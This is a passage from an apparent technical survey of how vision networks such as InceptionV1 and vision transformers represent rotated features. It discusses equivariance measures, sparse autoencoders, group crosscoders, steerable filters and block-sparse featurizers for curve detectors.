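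The method requires an assumption about how a hidden layer's activations should change when the input rotates. Gruver and colleagues rotated the grid back but left the channels in place, which is wrong for a layer whose neurons exchange roles. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, demonstrated the problem on networks designed to be exactly equivariant. In one test with sets of points instead of images, the local equivariance error was 1.00 for the exactly equivariant network and 0.25 for an untrained one. The comparison of 410 models avoids this problem because it used class scores. The problem still affects the division of error among layers, because a different assumption about the hidden layers would shift error from one layer to another without changing the total.

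### Matching channels

A more direct test for an exchange of roles is to look for each neuron's rotated partner. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) gave a network an image and a copy rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They rotated the layer's activation grids for the original image by the same angle. For each channel, they then found the highest correlation between its grid for the rotated copy and any of these grids. The layer's equivariance score is the average of these correlations over its channels. The invariance score is computed the same way, except that each channel is compared only with itself.

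According to Motyka (2022), in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a channel matches itself if its filter looks the same after the rotation, and two channels match each other if one filter is a rotated copy of the other. The toy spot filter is an example of the first case, and two of the toy edge filters are an example of the second.

Bruintjes and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits in three ways: with upright digits, with randomly rotated digits, and with randomly rotated digits whose angle the network also had to predict. In the early and middle layers, the equivariance scores were about the same in all three cases and much higher than the invariance scores. This fits the rotated families in InceptionV1 and suggests that such families don't depend on rotated training data.

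The study's results on augmentation and capacity concern shifts, not rotations. Random crops and RandAugment, a mixed set of image changes, increased equivariance to shifts in the middle and late layers of a ResNet. Left-right flips had no clear effect. Making another network's layers two, four or eight times wider reduced equivariance to shifts, perhaps because smaller networks have a greater need for efficient representations. Chance matches are unlikely to explain this reduction, because a wider layer has more chances of a good accidental match, which would raise its score.

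One comparison of architectures measured rotation in four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (which mixes information between image patches without convolution or attention). Before the final pooling step, the convolutional networks had higher rotation scores than the other two models. After pooling, the vision transformer had the highest score. Rotation scores in the hidden layers had little correlation with ImageNet accuracy, though six models are too few to settle the question.

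A low score could mean that a vision transformer responds less predictably to rotation, or that it spreads each feature over many neurons. In the example with mixed edge detectors, matching neurons one by one would miss an exact linear rule. A high score does not guarantee a consistent permutation, because several channels can have the same best match.

### One matrix for synthetic shapes

In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) fitted a matrix *M* to predict how a quarter-turn of an image changes a network's activations. This was one step in building a method for finding features. They required *M*² and *M*³ to predict the effects of two and three quarter-turns. On images of simple shapes, *M* explained more than 97 percent of the variance in the activations for rotated images in a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) and a vision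 transformer. This also held when they added reflections, which they represented with a second matrix.

The no-change baseline, which predicts that rotation leaves the activations as they were, makes these results look less alike:

| Images and model | Learned matrix | No change | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, convolutional network | 99.3% | 17.6% | 99% |
| Shapes, multilayer perceptron | 99.8% | 66.8% | 99% |
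| Shapes, vision transformer | 98.1% | 95.0% | 62% |
| Galaxies, convolutional network | 94.2% | 90.8% | 37% |
| Blood cells, vision transformer | 88.3% | 77.7% | 48% |

The last column divides the improvement over the baseline by the variance the baseline left unexplained. In the convolutional network trained on shapes, rotation changes the activations greatly, and the matrix predicts nearly all the change. In the vision transformer, the activations hardly change, so most of the 98.1 percent reflects approximate invariance. The matrix performs much worse on real images.

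Quarter-turns make a clean test because they need no interpolation, and the powers of *M* show whether the rule still works for several turns in a row. But the results don't show whether the rule works for the 22.5-degree steps that matter for curve detectors.

The images are also simple, which makes a good fit easier. Each image has one of eight shapes in each quadrant, so there are at most 112 combinations of shape, orientation and quadrant. The convolutional network and the perceptron each have 256 activations, enough to represent every combination separately, and a quarter-turn only permutes the combinations. Erdogan and Lucic also trained these two networks on rotated images, so the result does not show that they would learn such a rule from upright ones. The vision transformer is a better test of that, since it was an ordinary ImageNet model with no further training.

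An untrained network would be another useful baseline. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports how well a linear fit can recover the positions of objects in synthetic scenes from DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. The fit explained 88 percent of the variance with the trained model and up to 66 percent with random weights. This comparison concerns position, not rotation, but it shows how much of a good linear fit can come from the architecture and the images.

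A good fit may still fail to preserve what later layers use. Sun studied changes of hue and found that a random orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles) could score higher on a geometric measure than a correctly fitted matrix, even though it ruined the network's later computation. Lenc and Vedaldi guarded against this by passing the transformed activations to the rest of the network.

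### Larger vision transformers

In *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) argue that fixed-depth vision transformers cannot fully represent three-dimensional rotations. Their argument relies on a widely accepted but unproved conjecture about what shallow circuits can compute. In their experiments, the models' representations preserved the structure of transformations that can be applied in any order, such as shifts, but got worse at three-dimensional rotations as the number of successive rotations grew. Rotations of a flat image about its centre can also be applied in any order, so the argument does not rule out a linear rule for them.

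DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer trained without labels, produces patch features that are not invariant to quarter-turns. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a linear classifier to label image regions from these features, then turned the images, rotated the grid of features back, and applied the same classifier. The average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.76 to 0.46. It fell just as far in a version of the model without position information, so position encoding is probably not the main cause. Because the classifier was not refitted, the drop does not rule out that a quarter-turn changes the features by a linear rule that mixes them.

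*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares invariance more broadly, using the cosine similarity between a model's features for an image and for rotated copies of it. In all five models, similarity fell as the angle increased, most steeply in DINOv2 and less so in SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, which were trained on images and text. Again, similarity could fall even if the features changed in a perfectly regular way.

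Two recent methods try to detect such regular changes without fitting or assuming a matrix. Schlesinger and colleagues compute the similarity between every pair of images from a layer's activations, do the same for the rotated images, and compare the two sets of similarities. An orthogonal change of the activations preserves the similarities, so it gives a perfect score whether or not neurons exchange roles. Training on rotated data raised the final layer's score on most tasks, in both vision transformers and convolutional networks. The exception was colouring grey images, perhaps because that depends more on texture than on position.

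*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) instead looks for matching spatial patterns in a layer's activations before and after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the equivariance score fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. In a vision transformer, it began at 0.44, rose to 0.59 and ended at 0.47, while the invariance score stayed between 0.03 and 0.06. The rotations were at most 15 degrees, so these scores do not conflict with the results for quarter-turns. Schlesinger and colleagues also found that this method treats information as lost when a rotation moves it to other channels. Rotated copies move activity between channels in this way, so a low score is weak evidence against them.

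## Finding feature families automatically

Matching channels one by one misses any feature that a network spreads over several neurons. For example, InceptionV1's curve family has ten members because ten neurons in mixed3b detect single curves, so a curve feature without its own neuron looks like a gap in the family. Researchers now search for such features by training a second model on the network's activations. Some versions of this method also identify which features are rotated copies of each other.

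### Superposition

Mixed3b has 480 neurons, so at most 480 directions in its activations can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be almost at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have neurons. An active feature then slightly changes the readings for the others, which is called interference.

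Suppose two neurons represent five features, whose directions are spaced 72 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and a ReLU turn these into 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which removes the interference. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with a strength of 1, the result is 0, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0, so only feature 2 appears to be active, even though it is absent.

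Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and recover the list with a ReLU. The networks kept only the most important features, one per dimension, when all the features were usually active, but they stored more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active. Clear curves are also rare in photographs, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

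Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is one explanation for them. Suppose a left-facing curve activates neurons D and P equally, and a right-facing curve activates D and Q equally. P also responds to fur, and Q to object boundaries. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would list D as a double curve detector and find P and Q confusing. D and P together identify left-facing curves, even though no single neuron detects only those curves.

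### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such combinations without being given any labels. It approximates the activations *x* at one image position as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

where *b* is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is that feature's strength. The part called the encoder computes the strengths as *f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ), with learned weights *w*ᵢ and biases *c*ᵢ. The decoder adds up the directions. If *x̂* is the resulting approximation, training minimises

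‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction stops the model from avoiding the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths tiny. The objective is close to the one Olshausen and Field used on patches of photographs, with activations in place of pixels. The main difference is that an SAE calculates the strengths in one step instead of searching for the best ones.

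In the example, the penalty is lower when each of the two curves has its own feature. A left-facing curve gives activations of 1, 1 and 0 in D, P and Q. A dictionary with one direction per neuron needs two features of strength 1, so the sum in the penalty is 2. A single direction of length 1 halfway between D and P gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41, so the sum is 1.41.

### The missing curve detectors

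In June 2024, Gorton trained SAEs on the five early layers of InceptionV1. Each SAE had two to eight times as many features as its layer had neurons and was trained on about 5 billion activations. Most image positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

Some of the new features respond to drawn curves at angles that no single-curve neuron covers, filling several of the gaps in mixed3b. Others closely match the known curve detectors. This agreement is useful because training used no information about curves or the earlier list of neurons.

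Gorton also examined mixed3b 359, a double curve detector. It contributes mainly to three features, two of which respond to single curves and one to double curves. To test whether the double-curve feature was an autoencoder error, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

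A higher penalty tends to reduce all activations, so the fall alone would be weak evidence, but the increase in the single-curve features is more convincing. As in the example with D and P, the penalty is higher when the autoencoder reconstructs a left-facing curve from a double-curve feature and a correction than when it uses one feature that points in the right direction. The remaining double-curve feature therefore looks like an imperfect solution that a stronger penalty gradually removes.

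The method also separated other mixed responses. Olah and colleagues could not categorise neuron 44 in conv2d1, but the SAE divides the neuron's activity among features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. It contributes to a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature with the same orientation.

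Gorton calls this a very early report and presents the results as examples. They seemed representative of a general trend, but Gorton did not try to show this systematically, for instance by measuring what fraction of all features are easy to interpret. The work also does not test whether later layers use the new curve features. A curve halfway between two known detectors may weakly activate both, and an SAE can assign a separate feature to that combination even if no later neuron responds to it differently. Calculating the weights from the new features to mixed4a, or measuring the effect of removing the features, would help show whether later layers use them.

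Another limitation is that Gorton used only one branch of each mixed layer, assuming that a feature would stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size. For mixed3b this was the 5×5 branch, where the known curve detectors are concentrated. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Gorton later found that many features are spread across branches and that training on the whole layer is better.

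That follow-up applied SAEs to whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. The encoder and decoder also share their weights, which reduces the number of features that never activate. In mixed4b, the 5×5 branch contributes most to features for animals facing left and animals facing right. These feed into a mixed4c feature for animal faces, much as InceptionV1's separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads join in a later layer. This evidence also consists of examples, and the follow-up did not test whether the left-facing and right-facing features are mirror images.

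### The group crosscoder

An SAE produces a list of features without grouping them into families. In the toy layer with four edge filters, the features for a dark left side and a dark top could have the directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). These directions are at right angles, as those of two unrelated features might be. Nothing in the dictionary shows that one feature is a rotated copy of the other.

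Gorton addressed this in October 2024 by adapting the crosscoder, which *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) had introduced for language models. A crosscoder uses one set of feature strengths to reconstruct the activations of several layers. A feature can have a different direction in each layer and still count as the same feature, as long as it is active on the same inputs. Gorton's group crosscoder replaces the layers with rotated and reflected versions of one image.

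The group consists of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and the same 16 rotations combined with a reflection, for 32 transformations in total. Gorton recorded the mixed3b activations for all 32 versions of each ImageNet photograph. Gorton sampled ten points per image and followed each one to its new position as the image turned. The points all came from a central circle because rotation moves the corners out of the frame.

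The encoder receives only the activations for the untransformed photograph, *x*₀, and computes *f*(*x*₀) = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x*₀ + *b*ₑ). The decoder then predicts the activations for all 32 versions. Each feature's dictionary vector therefore has 32 blocks, one per transformation, and each block has 480 numbers, one per neuron in the layer, for a total of 15,360. If a feature detects a curve at one angle, its blocks contain the expected activations for that curve at each of the other angles. Because the encoder needs only one version of the image, feature visualization works as it does for an ordinary SAE.

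The sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its whole dictionary vector. Lindsey and colleagues usually added up the lengths of the vector's blocks instead, which makes it easier to find features that exist only in some layers. They say a single length is preferable when finding such features is not the aim. A single length suits rotations because a rotated photograph still produces activations in every version.

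### Comparing features by moving blocks

To compare two features, Gorton tried all 32 ways of rearranging one feature's blocks and kept the highest cosine similarity with the other. The toy layer shows why this works. Its four filters detect an edge with the dark side on the left, top, right and bottom, in that order. With quarter-turns only, the blocks of two features are:

| Clockwise turn | Dark-left feature | Dark-top feature |
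|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| 90° | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

The two columns have a cosine similarity of 0. Moving every block in the second column down one row, and the last block to the top, makes the columns identical, with a similarity of 1, so the features are related by a quarter-turn.

Reflections need an extra step because a clockwise turn looks anticlockwise in a mirror. To reflect a feature, Gorton swapped the 16 rotation blocks with the 16 reflection blocks and reversed the order of all but the first block in the new reflection half.

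The blocks within one feature also show its symmetry. The toy stripe filter has the same block at 0 and 180 degrees, while the edge filter's four blocks all differ.

Gorton made the full 32-by-32 comparison for three mixed3b features, from strongly curved to straight. The blocks of a curve feature matched again only after a full 360 degrees. The blocks of feature 295, a line detector, also matched after 180 degrees, or eight steps. These results agree with the predicted family sizes of 16 for curves and 8 for lines. The crosscoder needed no labels identifying the curve features.

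A high similarity shows that two features detect the same pattern at different angles, but it does not show that the layer is equivariant. Suppose the toy layer has no filter for a dark right side, so the third number is missing from every block in the table of edge features. Both columns still have the same four blocks in the same cyclic order, so they still match perfectly after the shift. The blocks record how the network responds to one pattern at a series of angles, whether or not it responds equally well at each one. To find gaps, a researcher would have to look inside the blocks or check which angles have their own features.

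The 180-degree match for a line is also partly guaranteed, because a line looks nearly the same after a half turn. The match confirms that feature 295 detects a line, but it is weak evidence of how the network handles rotation. The result for curves is more informative, because the network could have confused a curve with the same curve rotated by 180 degrees, as the curve detectors in earlier layers do when they produce echoes.

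### How clear are the clusters?

Gorton used the similarities to map all the features with UMAP, which places similar items close together. The features formed distinct clusters that largely corresponded to the families Olah and colleagues had proposed for mixed3b. A map of features from an ordinary SAE, trained on all of mixed3b, showed structure within the curve family but less obvious boundaries between families.

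Gorton judged the clusters by eye and did not calculate how well they agreed with the earlier catalogue. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so empty space between two groups on the map is not strong evidence that the families are separate. An independent clustering method, scored against the labels of all the neurons or features, would be a better test.

The comparison with the ordinary SAE also changed two things at once, because the group crosscoder was trained differently and only its features were compared by shifting blocks. Gorton describes an alternative that could separate the two effects, which is to record how strongly each ordinary SAE feature responds to all 32 versions of many images, then rearrange those responses in the same way. The resulting lists of responses are very long, which makes them harder to analyse. Gorton worked on this approach before the crosscoder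 but reports no results from it.

### One code for every rotation

The group crosscoder keeps a separate feature for each angle and groups the features afterwards. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead train an autoencoder to give all rotated versions of an image the same code, or list of feature strengths. They then restore the rotation with the matrix *M*, which they fitted to predict the effect of a quarter-turn.

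Let *a*(*x*) be the activations for an upright image *x*, and let *gᵖx* be the image after *p* quarter-turns. The encoder *E* and decoder *D* should satisfy

*D*(*E*(*a*(*gᵖx*))) = *a*(*x*)

so they produce the upright activations whichever version they receive. Applying the matrix *p* times then gives *Mᵖa*(*x*) ≈ *a*(*gᵖx*). Training the matrix separately lets the method adapt to networks that are only partly equivariant.

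The encoder has two layers because Erdogan and Lucic found that one layer may fail to become invariant. A weighted sum of the four toy edge responses is invariant only if all the weights are equal, so it measures only the total response. A layer built from such sums could not distinguish two edges at the same angle from two at right angles to each other, although rotating the whole image never turns one arrangement into the other. A second layer can combine the responses in ways that preserve this difference.

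Unlike a group crosscoder, this method does not need a larger dictionary for a larger group. With 256 activations and 2,048 features, an ordinary decoder has about 0.5 million weights. A group crosscoder's decoder would have 2.1 million for four rotations and 8.4 million for sixteen. This method adds only *M* to the ordinary decoder, which is about 66,000 weights for either group. To save these weights, it assumes that one matrix can describe how rotation affects every feature, which is a stronger assumption than the group crosscoder makes.

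### Tests on known features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Erdogan and Lucic first tested the method on artificial activations built from known features. They matched each known feature to one in the dictionary and measured the cosine similarity between the two directions. They also trained probes to detect each known feature from one or a few of the autoencoder's features.

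With families of 8, 16 and 32 members, the equivariant SAE recovered and detected the known features better than the baselines did, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. One baseline was a group crosscoder with many more parameters. This is their only experiment that directly compares the equivariant SAE with a group crosscoder, and its data came from a model of equivariant features, which suits the equivariant SAE's assumptions.

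Which version counts as upright makes some difference. When the researchers chose it at random for families of four, the average similarity to the known features was between 0.73 and 0.88, depending on the training objective and dictionary size. The score for detecting a known feature from a single dictionary feature fell from between 0.61 and 0.68 with 8 features in the dictionary to between 0.29 and 0.45 with 32.

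### Shapes, galaxies and blood cells

The next experiment used the same pictures of simple shapes as the test of *M*, with one shape in each quadrant. Erdogan and Lucic defined 180 questions about whether a picture contains a given shape. Some questions also specified the shape's orientation, its quadrant or both. For each question, they selected a few useful features, reconstructed the activations from those alone, and trained a probe on the result. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect probe.

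The table shows average scores for quarter-turns when each autoencoder could use four features per image and each probe could use eight. The wide SAE has a larger dictionary, with room for a separate feature at each angle.

| Question specifies | Ordinary SAE | Wide SAE | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Shape and quadrant | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
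| All three | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The gains in the lower three rows call for some caution because the equivariant SAE seems to be given part of the answer. Its code is the same for every rotation, so *M* needs the number of turns *p* from another source to restore the rotated activations. The researchers know *p* because they turned the images. In this dataset, *p* also determines the orientation of every shape, since all the shapes start upright and turn together. The gain is smaller on questions about the shape alone, which avoid this problem.

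The tests on real images are fairer in this respect, because their labels do not depend on rotation and the probes used the codes without *M*. One network processed 10,000 galaxy images in four classes, and the other processed nearly 42,000 images of blood cells in 18 classes. Probes that used the equivariant SAEs' codes were the most accurate in both experiments. For galaxies, they matched a probe that used the network's full activations when the SAEs had enough features.

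A training objective that required the same reconstruction for every rotation worked better for galaxies, while one that required the same code worked better for blood cells. Someone applying the method to a new network would probably have to try both objectives.

An earlier version of the work compared an equivariant SAE that had a two-layer encoder mainly with ordinary SAEs that had one-layer encoders. An ordinary SAE with a two-layer encoder did better than those and sometimes matched the equivariant one, so part of the apparent benefit of equivariance came from the deeper encoder. In the revised experiments, every SAE has a two-layer encoder, so encoder depth can't explain the remaining gain.

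### Why worse reconstruction can give better features

The equivariant SAEs generally had larger reconstruction errors than ordinary ones for the galaxies, the blood cells and a vision transformer that processed the shapes, though they reconstructed the activations of two smaller shape networks better than ordinary SAEs of similar size did. The larger errors show that reconstruction error is a poor guide to which features are useful.

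Suppose an ordinary SAE has four features for a C-shape, one per orientation, and each orientation is equally common. A probe that may use only one of these features finds a quarter of the Cs and makes no false detections, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. A probe that uses an invariant feature finds all of them and scores 1. Reconstruction error does not measure this difference, because the four separate features together can also reconstruct every C perfectly.

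The equivariant SAE also has fewer ways to reduce its error. Any change under rotation that *M* cannot predict causes errors in the reconstruction of a turned image, even if the code is perfect. *M* was less accurate for the galaxies and blood cells than for the shapes. An ordinary SAE can reduce these errors by learning a separate feature for each exception, but this splits the pattern among more features.

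The method has not been tested on InceptionV1's curves. Ordinary photographs already contain curves at every angle, so a curve in its original position and one that a researcher has rotated can produce almost the same activations. The autoencoder would have to reconstruct the first as it is and the second as it was before the rotation. This problem does not make the method useless, since galaxies and blood cells have no natural upright position either, but it could weaken the results for a small, common pattern like an arc.

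### Grouping features without choosing a group

Both methods require the researcher to choose the transformations in advance. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) group ordinary SAE features by which ones are active together, so they don't need rotated images. They start from the premise that many properties of an input, such as temperature in a text or the angle of a curve, vary continuously, while an SAE has a fixed list of directions.

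An SAE can represent such a property in two ways. If the angle of a curve traced a circle in a plane, four directions at right angles would be enough, with the two nearest ones active at most angles. At 30 degrees, their strengths would be 0.87 and 0.5, giving a sparsity penalty of 1.37. The alternative, called tiling, is to have many directions around the circle, each active only for a small range of angles. A single direction of strength 1 could then represent 30 degrees, which would lower the penalty to 1. In a language model, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, with features that covered ranges of different sizes and partly duplicated one another.

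An autoencoder can start tiling a circle at any angle, so two training runs may produce different features that describe the same activations equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason SAE dictionaries vary between runs. The new features show that mixed3b's activations distinguish curves at angles where no single neuron is tuned. But the number of these features and their exact angles may depend on the autoencoder, so it makes little sense to ask how many curve features the layer really has.

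To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues record whether each feature is on or off for many inputs. They then fit an Ising model, a tool from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for the effects of the other features. Both tendencies help identify a group, because features that jointly describe a value are active together, while features for distant parts of a range exclude each other. On artificial data built from known shapes such as circles and spheres, the resulting groups matched the true ones, which could not always be found by comparing the directions of the features.

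Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows further groups that the method found in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. In vision networks, the method could group features even when no exact transformation relates them, such as detectors for dogs with long and short snouts. However, it does not identify what relates the members of a group, so a researcher would still have to test whether they were rotated copies. *Structuring Sparsity* avoids the grouping step by using block-sparse featurizers, which can represent a family of curves in one small subspace.

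## Curve orientation as one continuous feature

Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find features that fill several gaps between the curve neurons, but another training run could place such features at different angles. One possible reason, argued in *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), is that InceptionV1 represents a curve's angle as a single continuous quantity, and each neuron or dictionary feature responds to one slice of its range. The mathematics behind this idea is older and starts with filters that a computer can turn to any angle without storing a copy for each.

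### Steerable filters

The toy edge filter has −1, 0, 1 in every row, so each weight equals *x*, the horizontal distance from the centre. After a clockwise quarter-turn, each weight equals *y*, the distance downwards. At any other angle θ, the weights are *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ, which is 0.87*x* + 0.5*y* at 30 degrees. A round Gaussian window looks the same at every angle, so multiplying the weights by one does not affect this rule. The product is the first derivative of a Gaussian, apart from a constant factor, and therefore

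*G*(θ) = cos θ · *G*ₓ + sin θ · *G*ᵧ

where *G*ₓ and *G*ᵧ are the horizontal and vertical derivatives.

A filter's response is a weighted sum of pixels, so combining filters combines their responses in the same way. If *G*ₓ gives 3 and *G*ᵧ gives 4, the filter at angle θ gives 3 cos θ + 4 sin θ, which equals 5 cos(θ − 53°). The strongest response is 5, at 53 degrees, although neither of the two filters has that orientation. The orbit of this filter contains infinitely many filters, but they all lie in a plane, so the responses of *G*ₓ and *G*ᵧ determine all the others.

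Freeman and Adelson's *The design and use of steerable filters* (1991) developed this idea into a general method for building a filter at any angle from a small fixed set of filters. *Deformable kernels for early vision* compares rotation with changes of phase, for which two filters a quarter-cycle apart are enough to calculate the response at any phase. The energy model of complex cells uses the same kind of pair.

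Filters with more stripes need a larger set of basis filters. The second derivative of a Gaussian depends on the square of *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ. This square contains *x*², *xy* and *y*² in proportions that change with θ, so the filter's rotated copies span three dimensions.

### Fourier modes of angle

Any response that varies smoothly with angle is a sum of a constant and a series of waves around the circle. The wave with *n* cycles per full turn, called Fourier mode *n*, is a weighted sum of cos *n*θ and sin *n*θ. The first-derivative filter's responses contain only mode 1. More generally, *Steerable Wedge Filters for Local Orientation Analysis* (Simoncelli and Farid, 1996) cites Freeman and Adelson's result that two basis filters per mode are enough to steer a filter exactly.

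Rotation acts on each mode separately because sliding a wave with *n* cycles around the circle gives another wave with *n* cycles. For a turn by α,

cos *n*(θ + α) = cos *n*α · cos *n*θ − sin *n*α · sin *n*θ

and the sine follows a similar rule. The pair (cos *n*θ, sin *n*θ) is a point on a circle in its own plane, and turning the curve by α moves that point by *n*α. A quarter-turn moves the mode 1 point by 90 degrees, the mode 2 point by 180 and the mode 3 point by 270. No mode affects another.

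This describes small rotations better than an exchange of roles between neurons does. Ten evenly spaced detectors exchange roles exactly only when the image turns by a multiple of 36 degrees. They do not do so when it turns by 10 degrees, but the point for each mode *n* still moves by 10*n* degrees. These planes are examples of the group theory representations that Olah and colleagues, in a technical note, compare to frequencies in an ordinary Fourier transform.

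Rotating by 180 degrees leaves every even mode unchanged and reverses the sign of every odd one, so a response that repeats after 180 degrees contains only even modes. Standard steerable filters are either symmetric or antisymmetric, so their squared responses repeat after 180 degrees whatever the image contains. Simoncelli and Farid show that these filters therefore give two peaks instead of one at the end of a line, where the line continues in only one direction.

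Simoncelli and Farid fixed this with wedge-shaped filters that mix odd and even modes. Five modes (ten filters) gave a single peak at the end of a line but blurred the two arms of a corner together. Nine modes (18 filters) separated the arms. Adding higher modes also narrows the tuning of any other response. For example, cos θ falls to half its maximum at 60 degrees, and (cos θ + cos 2θ)/2 at 39 degrees.

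### Block-sparse featurizers

An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents each feature by one direction. A block-sparse featurizer uses a block of several directions, so one feature can occupy a small subspace. It approximates the activations *x* as

*x* ≈ Σ *z*ᵢ*D*ᵢ

where *D*ᵢ contains the directions of block *i* and *z*ᵢ is a list of coordinates, one per direction. The featurizer keeps the *k* blocks whose coordinate lists have the greatest length, in the geometric sense, and sets the rest to zero.

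The curve experiment uses the version that *Structuring Sparsity* calls Grassmannian, in which the directions within each block are perpendicular and have length 1. It encodes *x* by taking the dot product of *x* with each direction and multiplying by one learned constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a term that trains blocks just below the cut-off to reconstruct what the chosen blocks missed.

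The coordinates can be negative, unlike the feature strengths in a standard sparse autoencoder. If the angle of a curve traced a circle in a plane, the coordinates at 150 degrees would be −0.87 and 0.5. A ReLU would set the −0.87 to zero, so the block could reproduce only the quarter of the circle where both coordinates are positive.

Blocks also remove the advantage of tiling, which lowers the sparsity penalty by using a separate direction for each small range of angles. A block with coordinates 0.87 and 0.5 has length √(0.87² + 0.5²) ≈ 1, the same as at any other angle, so one block can represent the whole circle without increasing the penalty.

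For such a circle, the length measures how strongly a curve is present and the coordinates give its angle. The length is invariant to rotation, while the coordinates are equivariant. *Structuring Sparsity* compares this with complex cells, whose energy model keeps the length and discards the position within the subspace. The axes inside a block are arbitrary because rotating them changes the coordinates but not the length or the reconstruction, so a single coordinate need not mean anything on its own.

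The researchers first tested the method on artificial data made from 128 components, half straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each data point was the sum of four components. On average, a single matching block explained 93 to 97 percent of a component's variance. An ordinary sparse autoencoder explained about 53 percent, even when it could use as many directions as the component needed. Because the data follow exactly the structure that block-sparse featurizers assume, this test shows that the method can find continuous features where they exist, but not that InceptionV1 contains them.

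### One block for every curve

The researchers then trained a featurizer on InceptionV1 with 16 directions per block and showed the network drawings of curves at angles around the full circle. One block stayed active at every angle, while individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features each responded only to a narrow range of angles.

As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the reconstruction traces a closed loop in its 16-dimensional space. The researchers decomposed this loop into Fourier modes. Mode 1 accounted for 59 percent of the variance across angles, mode 2 for 18 percent and mode 3 for 12 percent. Each mode takes up two dimensions, so these three can fill six of the 16.

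*Structuring Sparsity* also shows loops that wind once, twice and three times in the planes of the three modes. The number of turns is partly a matter of definition, because a component made of cos 2θ and sin 2θ must go round twice. If the detectors were identical, evenly spaced rotated copies, the loops would also have to be perfect circles at right angles to one another. Uneven spacing would distort the loops without breaking them. A continuous representation of angle can therefore have the same gaps and irregularities as the ten curve neurons, so finding one does not establish equivariance.

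A block of 16 directions has room for all ten curve neurons as ten separate directions. Such a block would also stay active at every angle, as long as at least one neuron responded. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a continuous feature from a set of separate detectors sharing a block. Repeating it with two, four and six directions would show how much of the response to curves a smaller subspace can hold.

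*Structuring Sparsity* examines block size more generally in the vision transformer DINOv3, where blocks with 16 directions had an average stable rank of about three. Stable rank estimates the number of dimensions in use but depends heavily on the strongest direction. Effective rank, another measure in the paper, gave about ten dimensions for the same blocks. The estimated size of a typical feature therefore depends on how much weight the measure gives to weaker directions.

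The curve block is still informative because training used no labels for curves. The featurizer could have split the angles between several blocks or combined some of them with unrelated patterns. Neighbouring detectors often respond to the same curve, so putting them in one block uses one of the *k* places instead of two. Training put all the angles in one block, which is good evidence that the curve family belongs together.

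### What the null baseline rules out

Any periodic response has a Fourier expansion, so finding some variance in modes 2 and 3 means little by itself. An appendix to *Structuring Sparsity* tests whether noise could have produced that variance. The researchers took the network's response to curves at 1,800 angles, replaced everything except mode 1 with random noise of the same total variance, and passed the result through the trained block.

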